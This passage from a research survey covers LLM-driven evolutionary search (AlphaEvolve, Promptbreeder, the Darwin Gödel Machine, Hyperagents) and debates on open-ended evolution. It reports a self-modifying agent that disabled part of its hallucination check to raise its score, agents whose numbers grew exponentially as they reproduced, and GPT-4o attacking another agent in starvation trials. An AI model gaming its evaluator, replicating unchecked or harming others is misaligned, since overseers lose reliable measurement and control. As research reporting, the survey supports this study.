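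AlphaEvolve uses ordinary artificial selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. Writing a good scoring function is still hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

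### Evolving the instructions for mutation

The instructions in a prompt affect which edits a model makes, so it can be worth evolving the instructions as well. AlphaEvolve offers this as an option, and *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) is built around it. Promptbreeder evolves *task-prompts*, text that helps a language model answer a certain kind of question, such as school mathematics problems. Each individual usually consists of two task-prompts and a *mutation-prompt*, an instruction for changing them.

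If $P$ is a task-prompt and $M$ a mutation-prompt, the basic mutation is

$$P'=\mathrm{LLM}(M+P),$$

where $+$ joins two texts and $\mathrm{LLM}$ stands for the language model's reply. The mutation-prompt can change in the same way:

$$M'=\mathrm{LLM}(H+M).$$

Here $H$ is a fixed instruction, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The system then applies the new mutation-prompt to the individual's task-prompt. Seven other operators use methods such as combining prompts or working backwards from a correct answer to an instruction that might have produced it.

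In each selection tournament, the program draws two individuals, scores their task-prompts on 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A run with 50 individuals and 20 to 30 generations produces only 500 to 750 mutants.

A mutation-prompt has no score of its own, so it spreads if the task-prompts it produces tend to win, much as recipes for variation spread in AutoDoG. On a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO, a method from the same period that uses one fixed mutation instruction. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which a person would be unlikely to choose. Removing any of the self-referential operators worsened results in nearly all cases. But the largest benefit came from having the model rephrase the task at the start of a run, so the case for evolving the mutation-prompts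 is weaker than the overall result suggests.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most changes to a real system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The individuals are coding agents, programs that call a language model and let it use tools to write software. The language model stays fixed while the agent's own code evolves, including its prompts, its tools and the order in which it does things. The first agent could only run commands and edit files.

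In each round, the system picks a parent agent from an archive and examines how that agent handled a coding task. It then describes one general improvement, which the parent makes to its own code. The system tests the resulting child on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Because changing an agent is itself a programming task, the researchers assume that an agent with a higher test score will also be better at improving itself.

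A fixed formula determines the choice of parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a successor from some of the same researchers, give a closely similar version. An agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\mathrm{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the average score of the top three agents. Its chance of being the next parent is its share of the total weight. Suppose $\alpha_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and already has nine children has a weight of 0.05, while one that scores only 0.3 but has no children has a weight of 0.12. The weaker agent is more than twice as likely to become the next parent.

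Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because in August 2026 the starting agent of a later system solved 68.3% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks before any evolution.

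The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, and no further evolution, the initial agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

Informed edits alone weren't enough. When the researchers removed the archive, each agent modified the latest working version, and a bad change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through agents that scored lower than their parents. The Avida lineage that evolved EQU had also passed through a large loss of fitness.

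A Darwin Gödel Machine can also learn to exploit its evaluation. Zhang and colleagues tried using the system to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up, such as the results of tests it never ran. One agent raised its score by disabling part of the check instead of fixing the fault. The candidate that deleted GenProg's answer files found a similar weakness through blind mutation. A language model can work out from the code how a check operates, so it may find such a weakness in far fewer attempts.

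### Successors in 2026

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how useful it is as a parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore uses the record of an agent's *clade*, the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 7 of 10 tasks but its descendants only 10 of 40, while agent B has solved 5 of 10 and its descendants 30 of 40. The system favours B, whose clade has solved 35 of 50 tasks, against 17 of 50 for A's. The designer has thus written an advantage for lineages with good offspring into the scoring rule, whereas in a genetic algorithm such lineages gain that advantage without being scored for it.

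*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but changed what agents see when they edit themselves. Earlier systems showed an agent its record on one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent two of its own attempts on different tasks, which helps distinguish a general weakness from a one-off failure. It can also show how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The first agent can adapt what worked rather than copy the other's code, so useful behaviour can pass between lineages without crossover.

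Both systems started from the same agent, which used a Qwen model with 35 billion weights.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot sample | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified sample | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

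Each run on the first two tests made only 24 edits, after which a genetic algorithm with random mutation would barely have begun its search. The five-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to three tasks in a sample of 60. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. The lead on Polyglot is much larger, and the best agent scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 tasks.

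The Darwin Gödel Machine still relied on a fixed, hand-written prompt to turn an agent's failures into a plan for improving it. In *Hyperagents*, each individual contains both the code that solves tasks and the code that modifies agents, and it can rewrite either. After 100 rounds, the median score for predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper was 71%, compared with 0% at the start. (The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain was learning to answer properly.)

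Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved code for modifying agents on a new problem, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics. They froze that code and let it produce new graders for 50 rounds. The median improvement was 62 percentage points with code that had evolved on other problems, compared with zero for the original modifying code. The evolved code had gained a record of past scores and a memory for notes on what had worked.

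This is good evidence that a system can evolve a better variation operator, but it doesn't show runaway improvement. When the modifying code could evolve for 200 rounds on the grading problem, agents that started with the transferred code reached 64% and agents that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Models as judges

Some qualities are easier to describe than to measure, as the attempts to score schooling showed. A language model can judge such qualities from a description. AlphaEvolve can use a separate model to grade how simple a program is, then either add the grade to the program's other scores or apply a minimal criterion by discarding programs that fail.

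Language models can also judge novelty or compare candidates directly. OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC use a model to estimate what people would find interesting, so designers don't have to define novelty as a distance between behaviours. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places both systems between *Evolution through Large Models* and the Darwin Gödel Machine in the history of the field. According to *From Text to Life* (2024), EvoLLM goes furthest by treating the language model as a complete evolutionary algorithm.

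A language model can affect selection even when it isn't asked to judge. One of Promptbreeder's operators gives the model a list of existing task-prompts and asks it to add another. In early trials that included the prompts' scores, the model failed to interpret the scores and copied entries from the list. It also tended to imitate entries near the end. In one version of the operator, Fernando and colleagues therefore put the best prompts last, so that the model's bias contributed to selection. The new prompts were then too similar to those entries, so they weakened the bias by falsely telling the model that the list ran from best to worst. If they had put the worst prompts last, the same bias would have favoured bad ones.

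The paper-review agents in *Hyperagents* show how much judges can differ even when their accuracy is similar. One agent's notes give these figures for three generations of a run:

| Generation | Correct decisions | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% |

The first two judges are almost equally accurate, but the second accepts twice as many papers. If these judges decided which candidates could reproduce, switching from the first to the second would double the number of parents. The third judge came from an attempt to correct a bias towards rejection. The figures imply that the conferences had accepted about half of the papers, so the third judge must have accepted roughly 92% of the rest.

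Using the same model, or two similar ones, both to write mutants and to judge them creates a further risk. Suppose 20% of the programs in a population fail on empty input. These programs are shorter, and the judge misses the fault and scores shorter code higher, so it passes 90% of them but only 80% of the correct ones. If all the programs that pass have equally many offspring, the faulty share grows to about 45% in ten rounds, even without new faults. If the model that writes the mutants is prone to the same mistake, it also introduces new faults, so the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation both increase the faulty share. A single test with an empty input would remove every faulty program.

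The Promptbreeder trials found a bias in a model that writes mutants, and the paper-review figures show biases in judges, but neither experiment measured how much the two kinds of bias overlap. Systems that run the code and check the result are better protected against shared bias. The Mendel Gödel Machine selected agents using tests that the agents couldn't see, and they still did well when Liu and colleagues replaced the Qwen model with one from DeepSeek. On the SWE-bench sample, the evolved agent scored 75% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the starting agent scored 45%. An agent that had merely adapted to Qwen's quirks would probably not have gained so much.

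### Who makes the four decisions

In these systems, much of the third decision has moved from the designer to the candidates or to a model that works on them. The other three decisions have moved much less.

| Decision | AlphaEvolve | Promptbreeder | Darwin Gödel Machine | *Hyperagents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is copied | Programs that the database draws | The winner of each pair | Agents that a fixed formula favours | As in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
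| Who is removed | Programs that are wrong or score badly | The loser of each pair | Only agents that can't run or edit code | Only agents that can't run |
| How variants arise | A model edits the parent | A model follows evolved instructions | The parent edits itself, following a plan from a fixed prompt | The parent edits itself, including its way of editing |
| What is scarce | Places in the database and testing time | 50 places | 80 rounds of editing and testing | Usually 100 or 200 rounds |

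The two archives remove almost no agents, so the agents compete to reproduce rather than to survive. People supply the rounds, and an agent can get more of them only through its weight in the formula. Harris assumes a similar division of labour in his theory, with AIs designing their descendants and people allocating the computing resources.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe a "breeder" scenario, in which people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. They count evolutionary prompt search and self-rewarding agents among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution. That seems right for variation, but all four systems in the table still fit the breeder scenario.

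A frozen language model that judges candidates with a fixed prompt is still a proxy for the designer, even if its verdicts surprise the designer. The baseline reviewer in *Hyperagents*, for example, comes with two alternative sets of instructions, one to reject a paper when unsure and the other to accept it. If such a reviewer chose parents, an experimenter could change which candidates reproduced by swapping the instructions, even if the candidates behaved exactly the same.

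A judge can evolve and still have little influence over which agents reproduce. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a step in which they try a task several times and ask a model to pick the best attempt. The paper-review agents, which are judges from the start, rewrote their own criteria. Agents inherit these ways of judging, and better ones spread. But agents use them to choose between solutions or papers, and the benchmark and the formula still determine which agents become parents.

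A judge is fully part of the evolving population when lineages inherit it and its verdicts determine which individuals reproduce, as with peahens choosing mates. *Hyperagents* comes closest to this in some preliminary experiments, where the system may also change its rule for choosing parents. Even in those experiments, Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator, the tasks and the number of rounds fixed to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. If each lineage carried its own rule for choosing parents, a rule that favoured the lineage's own members could spread without any of them solving more tasks.

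## Does open-ended evolution require endogenous fitness?

Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator in *Hyperagents* fixed so that agents couldn't game it. According to a long-standing argument in artificial life, a fixed evaluator also limits what evolution can produce. On this view, *open-ended evolution*, which keeps producing new kinds of adaptation, needs fitness to come from the evolving population itself.

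Whether open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness depends partly on how open-endedness is defined. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a 2015 workshop in York, separate the observable signs of open-endedness from the mechanisms that might produce them. If the definition includes natural selection, the requirement follows from the definition, but the question remains open if the definition includes only signs, such as a continuing supply of new adaptations or growing complexity. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report considerable agreement on the signs but less on the mechanisms. They also summarise an article in which Bedau argues that the field has few model examples of open-ended systems.

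Some signs of open-ended evolution are easy to produce. At the York workshop, Channon pointed out that selecting bit strings for length would generate new adaptive traits indefinitely, since a longer string always beats a shorter one. A one-line fitness function would therefore meet the simplest definition of open-endedness. He concluded that an open-ended system must also accumulate adaptive success over time.

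### The case for endogenous fitness

Ray gave the best-known version of the argument when he described Tierra, whose programs copy themselves. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) quotes Ray's view that without self-reproduction the simulator must fix the selection mechanisms in advance, so the organisms are "not free to invent their own fitness functions". Ray expected freely evolving creatures to find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of. Taylor lists Norman Packard and Thomas Miconi among those who have argued for avoiding an explicit fitness function.

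Channon and Damper argue that artificial selection can select only for what the designer specified, so anything else that emerges must come from natural selection. But a score usually specifies a result and not how to achieve it, which is how Sims got creatures that fell over when he scored them for speed. Channon and Damper also settle part of the question by definition, acknowledging that evolutionary emergence requires natural selection "by our definitions".

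A better argument is that a designer may eventually run out of goals to supply. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) doubt that any person could write a series of tasks rich enough to continue without limit. Evolution can extend the series itself, as when trees made giraffes possible. Avida, by contrast, rewards nine functions. An organism that performs all of them can still evolve to copy itself faster, but it can't earn any more rewards.

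Taylor gives a related reason in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*. If the system's own parts carry out evaluation, then how evaluation works can evolve too. A designer can program an outside rule to change, but it will change only in ways the designer provided for.

### Why natural selection isn't enough

Tierra had self-reproduction and no fitness function, yet each run eventually stalled. New variants still appeared, but their differences did not affect reproduction. Taylor reports that similar worlds also tend to settle after an initial burst of activity. Conrad and Pattee, who built one of the first artificial ecosystems, had already concluded in 1970 that variation and natural selection may not be enough, even in an ecosystem.

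One problem Taylor sees in Tierra is its narrow range of possible interactions. Programs can run each other's code, which allows parasites and defences against them but not much else. Holland's Echo has a similar limit. Its simulator interprets every agent's genes as instructions for a fixed set of actions, so no mutation can add a new action.

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, lists five requirements:

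1. Individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
2. A medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
3. Individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another.
5. A continuing drive to evolve.

These requirements can conflict. Tierra's programs are robust because, unlike warriors in Core War, they can't be overwritten by other programs. But this protection also limits how programs can affect each other, which weakens the drive to evolve.

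In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out one way to meet the third requirement. His theoretical machine carries a description of itself. It follows the description to build an offspring, and it also copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. If a mutation adds a part to the description, the offspring has the new part and can pass it on. Organisms can also become more complex by merging or by taking up each other's genes.

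The fifth requirement is that the pressures on a population keep changing. They can change because other organisms evolve, organisms alter their surroundings, or a species moves somewhere new.

Taylor's list doesn't rule out a fitness function. He leaves open how an engineer could add one and still keep the drive going. He also claims that the five requirements are sufficient, which would be hard to test. If a system that seemed to meet all five stalled, one could always reply that its medium wasn't rich enough or its drive didn't continue. *Routes to Open-Endedness* is more specific about what a medium needs. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) proposes a different list, which adds fission, fusion and cooperation to variation, heredity and selection.

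In *Routes to Open-Endedness*, Taylor also distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness. *Exploratory* open-endedness keeps finding new combinations of known elements, such as genes. *Expansive* open-endedness keeps adding new examples of a known kind, such as another species in an existing genus. *Transformational* open-endedness keeps producing things that need a new concept to describe them, as flight and eyesight once did. Taylor found that analysing how a system builds, evaluates and reproduces its individuals helps explain only the exploratory kind. He suggests, more tentatively, that the other two depend on what organisms consist of and on the laws of their world. If he is right, removing the fitness function from a world with five built-in actions would mostly yield new ways of combining those five.

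Evolution in these worlds may also have stalled because they were too small. Taylor notes that most held a few hundred or a few thousand individuals, whereas in surveys of wild species the median population needed for survival is about 5,000. Some participants in York suggested assuming that a system would be open-ended, given enough time and space, until someone finds a reason why it wouldn't be. Larger worlds, such as Bejjani and colleagues' world of over 60,000 agents, should make this easier to test.

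### Can an experimenter still select?

In novelty search, a program chooses every parent, yet the population keeps producing new behaviour. Taylor and colleagues accept that the method generates new adaptations, but only because it rewards novelty directly, and only if the system can produce more novelty. A robot in a closed maze, for example, has a limited number of distinguishable places to stop. POET keeps adding new obstacle courses, but builds them from a fixed list of features.

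*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) applies selection to Lenia, a family of simulations that extend Conway's Game of Life to continuous values and produce lifelike moving patterns. The program ranks patterns on several objectives, which keeps patterns that make different trade-offs. This produced a diverse population and, according to the paper, "may enable sustained innovation". The selection is still artificial because a program does the ranking, although the paper calls the objectives intrinsic.

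Nathaniel Virgo suggested in York that open-endedness might be a property of the fitness landscape, so that changing environments and coevolution would not be necessary. He presented this as a hypothesis worth taking seriously. The landscape would need many dimensions and many different kinds of solution. Fitter solutions would tend to be more complex, and small changes would lead from one solution to the next. If he is right, artificial selection could be open-ended with a rich enough fitness function.

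A long-running laboratory experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* gives his idea some support. The bacteria have kept getting fitter, and the curve that best fits their gains has no upper limit, although it rises more and more slowly. But several of the populations also evolved frequency-dependent fitness, in one case because different types specialised in different food and fed on each other's products. So even in a simple laboratory setting, the bacteria became part of the environment to which other bacteria adapted.

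### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley designed the artificial world Chromaria to test hypotheses about open-endedness one at a time. They proposed four necessary conditions. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they reproduce, and new individuals must create new ways of meeting it. Individuals must also decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world, and the system's representation of them should not limit how complex they can become. The conditions do not include competition or self-reproduction.

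Chromaria is a flat white world with coloured borders. Its creatures are coloured shapes that move under the control of neural networks, and each gets one attempt to plant itself. It succeeds if the proportions of colours on its body are close enough to those it senses on the ground. Successful creatures take turns to reproduce, without any ranking. Their bodies stay where they planted, so later creatures can plant on top of them. When a creature with a new mix of colours plants, its body gives similarly coloured creatures a new place to plant.

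To test the condition about new opportunities, Soros and Stanley prevented creatures from sensing each other in half of the runs, so these creatures could use only the original background. The researchers did ten runs of each version, with 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread to new places and colours in every normal run, but never when creatures couldn't sense each other. The variance in the creatures' positions was also larger in the normal runs, by a factor of 2.5 in one world and 3.4 in another.

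The result follows partly from the design, since creatures that can't sense others have fewer places to plant. It is still better evidence than comparing Tierra with Geb, which differ in dozens of ways, because Soros and Stanley changed only one thing. They did not show that the normal runs would have kept producing new forms indefinitely.

Soros and colleagues later varied how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground, in runs of 350,000 reproductions. They divided the possible colour mixes into 216 classes and counted how many appeared during each run.

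| Match required | Runs | Classes reached, on average | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Gradual, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| No condition | 10 | 216 | Chaos, then no further change |

With no condition on reproduction, every creature had an offspring, even if it never tried to plant. The world filled with colour at first, but eventually the entire breeding population lost the ability to try to plant, and crashing into walls became common. This happened in all ten runs.

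Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. But removing the criterion from Chromaria also removed nearly all selection, because a creature that planted well left no more offspring than one that hit a wall. Mutations that damaged planting could then accumulate. The experiment shows that some kind of selection is necessary, but not that it has to come from an explicit criterion, because no version included another source of selection, such as competition for food.

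Even a very weak condition may be enough to preserve behaviour. According to the papers, the program adds up the differences in the proportions of eight colours, and a 75% match allows a total difference of up to 2, which is the largest difference possible. At this setting, a creature could apparently plant almost anywhere that shared a colour with its body, once it had moved away from its birthplace. Yet creatures kept the ability to plant and became better at it.

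More variety did not always lead to more complex behaviour. At the 87.5% setting, the colours in the world became harder to tell apart, and some creatures stopped using them. These creatures moved in a smooth arc and planted once they faced a certain direction.

### What Geb's result shows

Bedau and Packard devised the statistical test for open-ended evolution that Geb passed. It tracks components, such as genes, and counts how long each has remained in use. A system passes if new components keep becoming established and the total count keeps growing. To check that selection is responsible, the experimenter runs a "shadow" population with the same number of births and deaths, but chooses at random which individuals reproduce and die. After Geb passed, Channon criticised two parts of the test. The shadow drifts away from the real population, which makes the comparison less and less meaningful.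 A single gene that never disappears can also raise the average count forever, even if all the other genes are short-lived. His revised test resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps, credits a gene only when it survives in the real population but not in the shadow, and measures the median as well as the average.

Geb passed the revised test in fifteen of twenty runs. Of the other five, three effectively died out, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

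The result is good evidence that new genes kept spreading and persisting because of selection, but much weaker evidence that agents kept developing new abilities. Each agent's network could have at most 20 neurons, the list of actions was fixed, and Channon could not identify the later behaviours. Soros and Stanley also note that critics dispute the test's assumption that a gene which persists must be useful.

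Channon's experiments also don't show that Geb passed because it lacked a fitness function. Testing that would require another version of Geb that has the same agents and actions but selects parents by a score.

According to Channon, Stout and Spector tried to pass the revised test with systems that were deliberately unlike life, and failed. With simple fitness functions, they found an apparent trade-off between innovation and persistence. Suppose a program rewards strings of letters for matching a target. Once the strings match it, their letters persist, but no new letter can be an improvement. If the program keeps replacing the target at random, new letters keep spreading, but old ones stop being useful. To pass the test, a fitness function has to keep rewarding new adaptations without making the old ones useless. Stout and Spector doubted that any simple function could do this, but they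 did not rule out a more complicated one, or one that changes as the population evolves.

### Three claims that often run together

The claim that open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness can mean that there must be no fixed objective, that individuals must copy themselves, or that fitness must depend on other evolving things. The systems differ on all three points.

| System | Fixed objective | Self-reproduction | Fitness depends on others that evolve | Result |
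|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | No | Yes | Yes | Adaptation stalled |
| Geb | No | No, the simulator makes the child | Yes | Most runs passed the activity test |
| Chromaria | No, but a fixed criterion | No | Yes | Continued change at moderate settings |
| Chromaria without sensing others | No, but a fixed criterion | No | No | Little change |
| Novelty search | No, but a fixed measure of difference | No | Yes | New behaviour while the system can supply it |

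Self-reproduction has the weakest support as a requirement for open-ended evolution. Tierra's programs copy themselves, but their evolution still stalled, while Geb passed the activity test even though its simulator builds every child. Technology is another counterexample, because inventions reproduce only when people copy them, and Channon and colleagues describe human culture as an apparent real-world case of open-ended evolution.

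Arthur (2026) goes further in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* and argues that adaptation doesn't require reproduction. He uses Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about $10^{25}$ years to find a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place once it appears, the search takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it has no offspring.

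Arthur gives three conditions for this kind of adaptation: a thing's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation is slow enough that earlier gains aren't lost. He applies them to Pando, an aspen grove that spreads from its own roots, and to neural networks in training. A lock doesn't make copies of itself, so it has no fitness in the usual sense, and its states only differ in how long they last.

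Arthur's argument weakens the case for self-reproduction but does little to weaken the case against a fixed objective, because the lock has a target phrase and a person writes the function that a neural network learns to minimise. Arthur also notes that this process makes things more complex only if complexity helps them persist, so it can produce adaptation without being open-ended.

The evidence moderately supports the claim that open-ended evolution rules out a fixed objective. Simple objectives either stop producing novelty or, like the reward for longer strings, produce only trivial novelty. Stout and Spector's failed attempts also support the claim, but a very rich fitness landscape, as Virgo suggests, may be an exception.

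The evidence best supports the claim that fitness must depend on other evolving things. A controlled experiment in Chromaria supports it, and in Geb, agents evolved to detect signals that an earlier species depended on. But Tierra's parasites and hosts also depended on each other, so this condition isn't sufficient for open-ended evolution. The condition also doesn't require natural selection. Soros and Stanley wrote Chromaria's planting rule and never changed it during a run, but the creatures' evolution kept changing which bodies could satisfy it.

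## Design features that shift control of reproduction to the evolving agents

Designers can give up much more control than Soros and Stanley did in Chromaria. Six features of a system affect how far the agents control their own reproduction:

1. Agents start their own copying.
2. Agents pay for copies with resources they have earned.
3. Agents disappear when they run out of something they need, and no experimenter culls them.
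4. Agents inherit the rules of variation along with everything else.
5. Runs continue without resets.
6. The environment contains other lineages and resources from outside the experiment.

A system can have any of these without the others.

### From a balancing task to a survival world

In CartPole, a standard machine learning exercise, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A genetic algorithm would score each controller by how long the pole stays up and copy the best ones.

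*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) turns the pole-balancing task into a world without a score. The world is a row of 32 cells that starts with one organism, a small neural network that behaves at random. Each organism balances its own pole and dies if the pole tips too far. In every time step, each living organism has the same fixed chance of replicating. When one replicates, the program picks one of the two neighbouring cells and puts a mutated copy there only if the cell is empty.

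These rules never compare two organisms, but an organism that lives longer gets more chances to replicate. Let $p$ be the chance of replicating in one step, $q$ the chance that the chosen cell is empty, and $T$ the average lifespan of a type. Its numbers then grow per step at a rate of about

$$r=pq-\frac{1}{T}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.05 and all organisms live for 100 steps on average. They fill the cells until $q$ has fallen to 0.2, where births balance deaths. A mutant type that lives for 1,500 steps then grows by about 0.9% per step and doubles its numbers every 74 steps. As it spreads, empty cells become rarer and $q$ falls to about 0.013, at which point the older type shrinks by about 0.9% per step. (The formula ignores the fact that copies land next to their parents.)

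In the experiment, the first 200 organisms lived for about 100 steps on average. The average jumped to 1,500 near the 225th organism, and some time after the 300th, an organism appeared whose pole never fell. Its descendants soon filled every cell, and deaths stopped. Reaching this point took about a minute of computing. Because a birth needs an empty cell, evolution must have stopped too, whereas a genetic algorithm would have kept replacing its population.

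The conversion gives the organisms control over their removal but not over their copying. Schmidgall and Hays built replication into the simulator and chose its probability and the size of the mutations. They gave every living organism the same chance of replicating. With one line of code, they could have reintroduced artificial selection, for example by letting only organisms younger than 50 steps replicate, without changing how the carts and poles behave.

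In CartPole, staying alive means scoring well, so selecting for survival favours the same controllers as selecting for score. In other games, the two favour different controllers. Space Invaders ends when the last alien dies, and organisms evolved to leave one alien alive and dodge its shots. In a boxing game, an organism died if its opponent took the lead. The early successful organisms raced to 100 points, which ended the match and killed them. Organisms that scored only when necessary and ran down the clock later replaced them.

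To get more useful behaviour, Schmidgall and Hays added hunger. In a tank game without hunger, organisms drove around avoiding other tanks. When destroying a tank relieved hunger, the evolved organism destroyed a median of 102 tanks over its five lives. A robot arm that fed by touching targets evolved to spin rapidly through every place a target could appear. Arms no longer evolved this behaviour once movement also used energy. Changing what counted as food gave the experimenters much of the influence that rewriting a score would have.

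### Starting a copy

When agents start their own copying, the timing and frequency of copying can become inherited traits, and a tendency to copy early and often can spread. Selection can still be artificial, however. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) classifies livestock breeding as artificial selection with natural reproduction, because the animals carry out reproduction but the farmer picks the parents. A programmer can control which agents reproduce by requiring approval for every copy, much as a farmer controls breeding by keeping animals apart.

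If nobody chooses the parents and food is plentiful, the population grows until something else runs out. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports this result for language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Staying in place used 1 unit of energy, moving used 2 and producing a child used 150, while each food source supplied 50. Agents died when they ran out of energy. Their instructions listed reproduction as a possible action but gave them no goal.

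The number of agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model, grew exponentially over 200 steps as they reproduced. The cost of running them grew too, so Masumori and Ikegami used only that model for this experiment. In later runs, they allowed reproduction only when there were fewer than 60 agents. Such a cap lets experimenters control the number of births but not choose the parents, and agents that try more often to reproduce are more likely to get a place when one opens.

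These agents copied themselves, earned the energy to do so and died when it ran out, but selection had almost nothing to act on because they all had the same instructions and Masumori and Ikegami describe no mutation. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behaviour to survival strategies in the human writing that the models learned from. If they are right, the behaviour existed before the first agent reproduced.

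Their evidence that this amounts to an instinct is weak. With two starving agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when it was also told that it was a player in a simulation game. These percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials. The agents do differ in another simulation, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which starts with eight language-model agents of different moral types, each with limited health and a maximum age, and tracks each type's share of the population until some types die out.

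### Paying for it

When agents pay for copies out of their own earnings, anything that brings in resources raises their fitness, and each copy leaves the parent with fewer resources for its own survival. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested part of this arrangement in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using agents that had to cover their own running costs in an imaginary currency.

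Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged agents 1 unit for every token, a word or piece of a word, that they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a mutated copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. The agents received no information about the payments and kept no memory between rounds.

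The team ran each market ten times, along with a neutral version that had no payments and chose parents and removals at random.

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed when using tokens carried a penalty but wrong answers did not. The successful prompts told the model to skip the intermediate steps it needed to answer correctly (one began "You are a silent calculator").

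After 25 rounds, the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round, because it used 160 tokens per answer and the break-even point was 100. The market kept going because the program gave each newcomer 1,000 units. With about two bankruptcies per round, this subsidy came to about 100 units per agent per round, as much as the agents earned by answering. The other market became profitable. Its agents needed 80% of their answers to be right to break even, and at 94% they made about 70 units a round.

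A parent in this experiment lost nothing when the program copied it, as in early versions of PolyWorld.

Pilgrim and colleagues write that selection emerges from the market instead of a specified fitness function, but they also compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The comparison is more accurate, at least for copying, because the program could have copied the five least profitable agents instead without changing any answer or payment. As long as the agents don't control which of them are copied, their earnings serve only as a score. If agents bought their own copies, an experimenter could still influence reproduction by changing the prices, and Pilgrim's two markets show how much a price change can alter a population.

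### Running out

An agent that is removed only when its resources run out needs to stay above a limit, as in viability evolution, rather than outperform other agents, though rivals can make this harder by taking resources it needs. Such a population can only shrink if there are no births. If a program allocates births, selection acts through lifespan, somewhat as in CartPole.

Experimenters can take back control of removal by culling agents or by rescuing those that would otherwise disappear. The temptation to rescue is strong because an unmanaged population can die out. Eiben and colleagues point out that controlling population size is trivial in a genetic algorithm, but that it can be very hard to keep evolving robots or bacteria from dying out or multiplying out of control.

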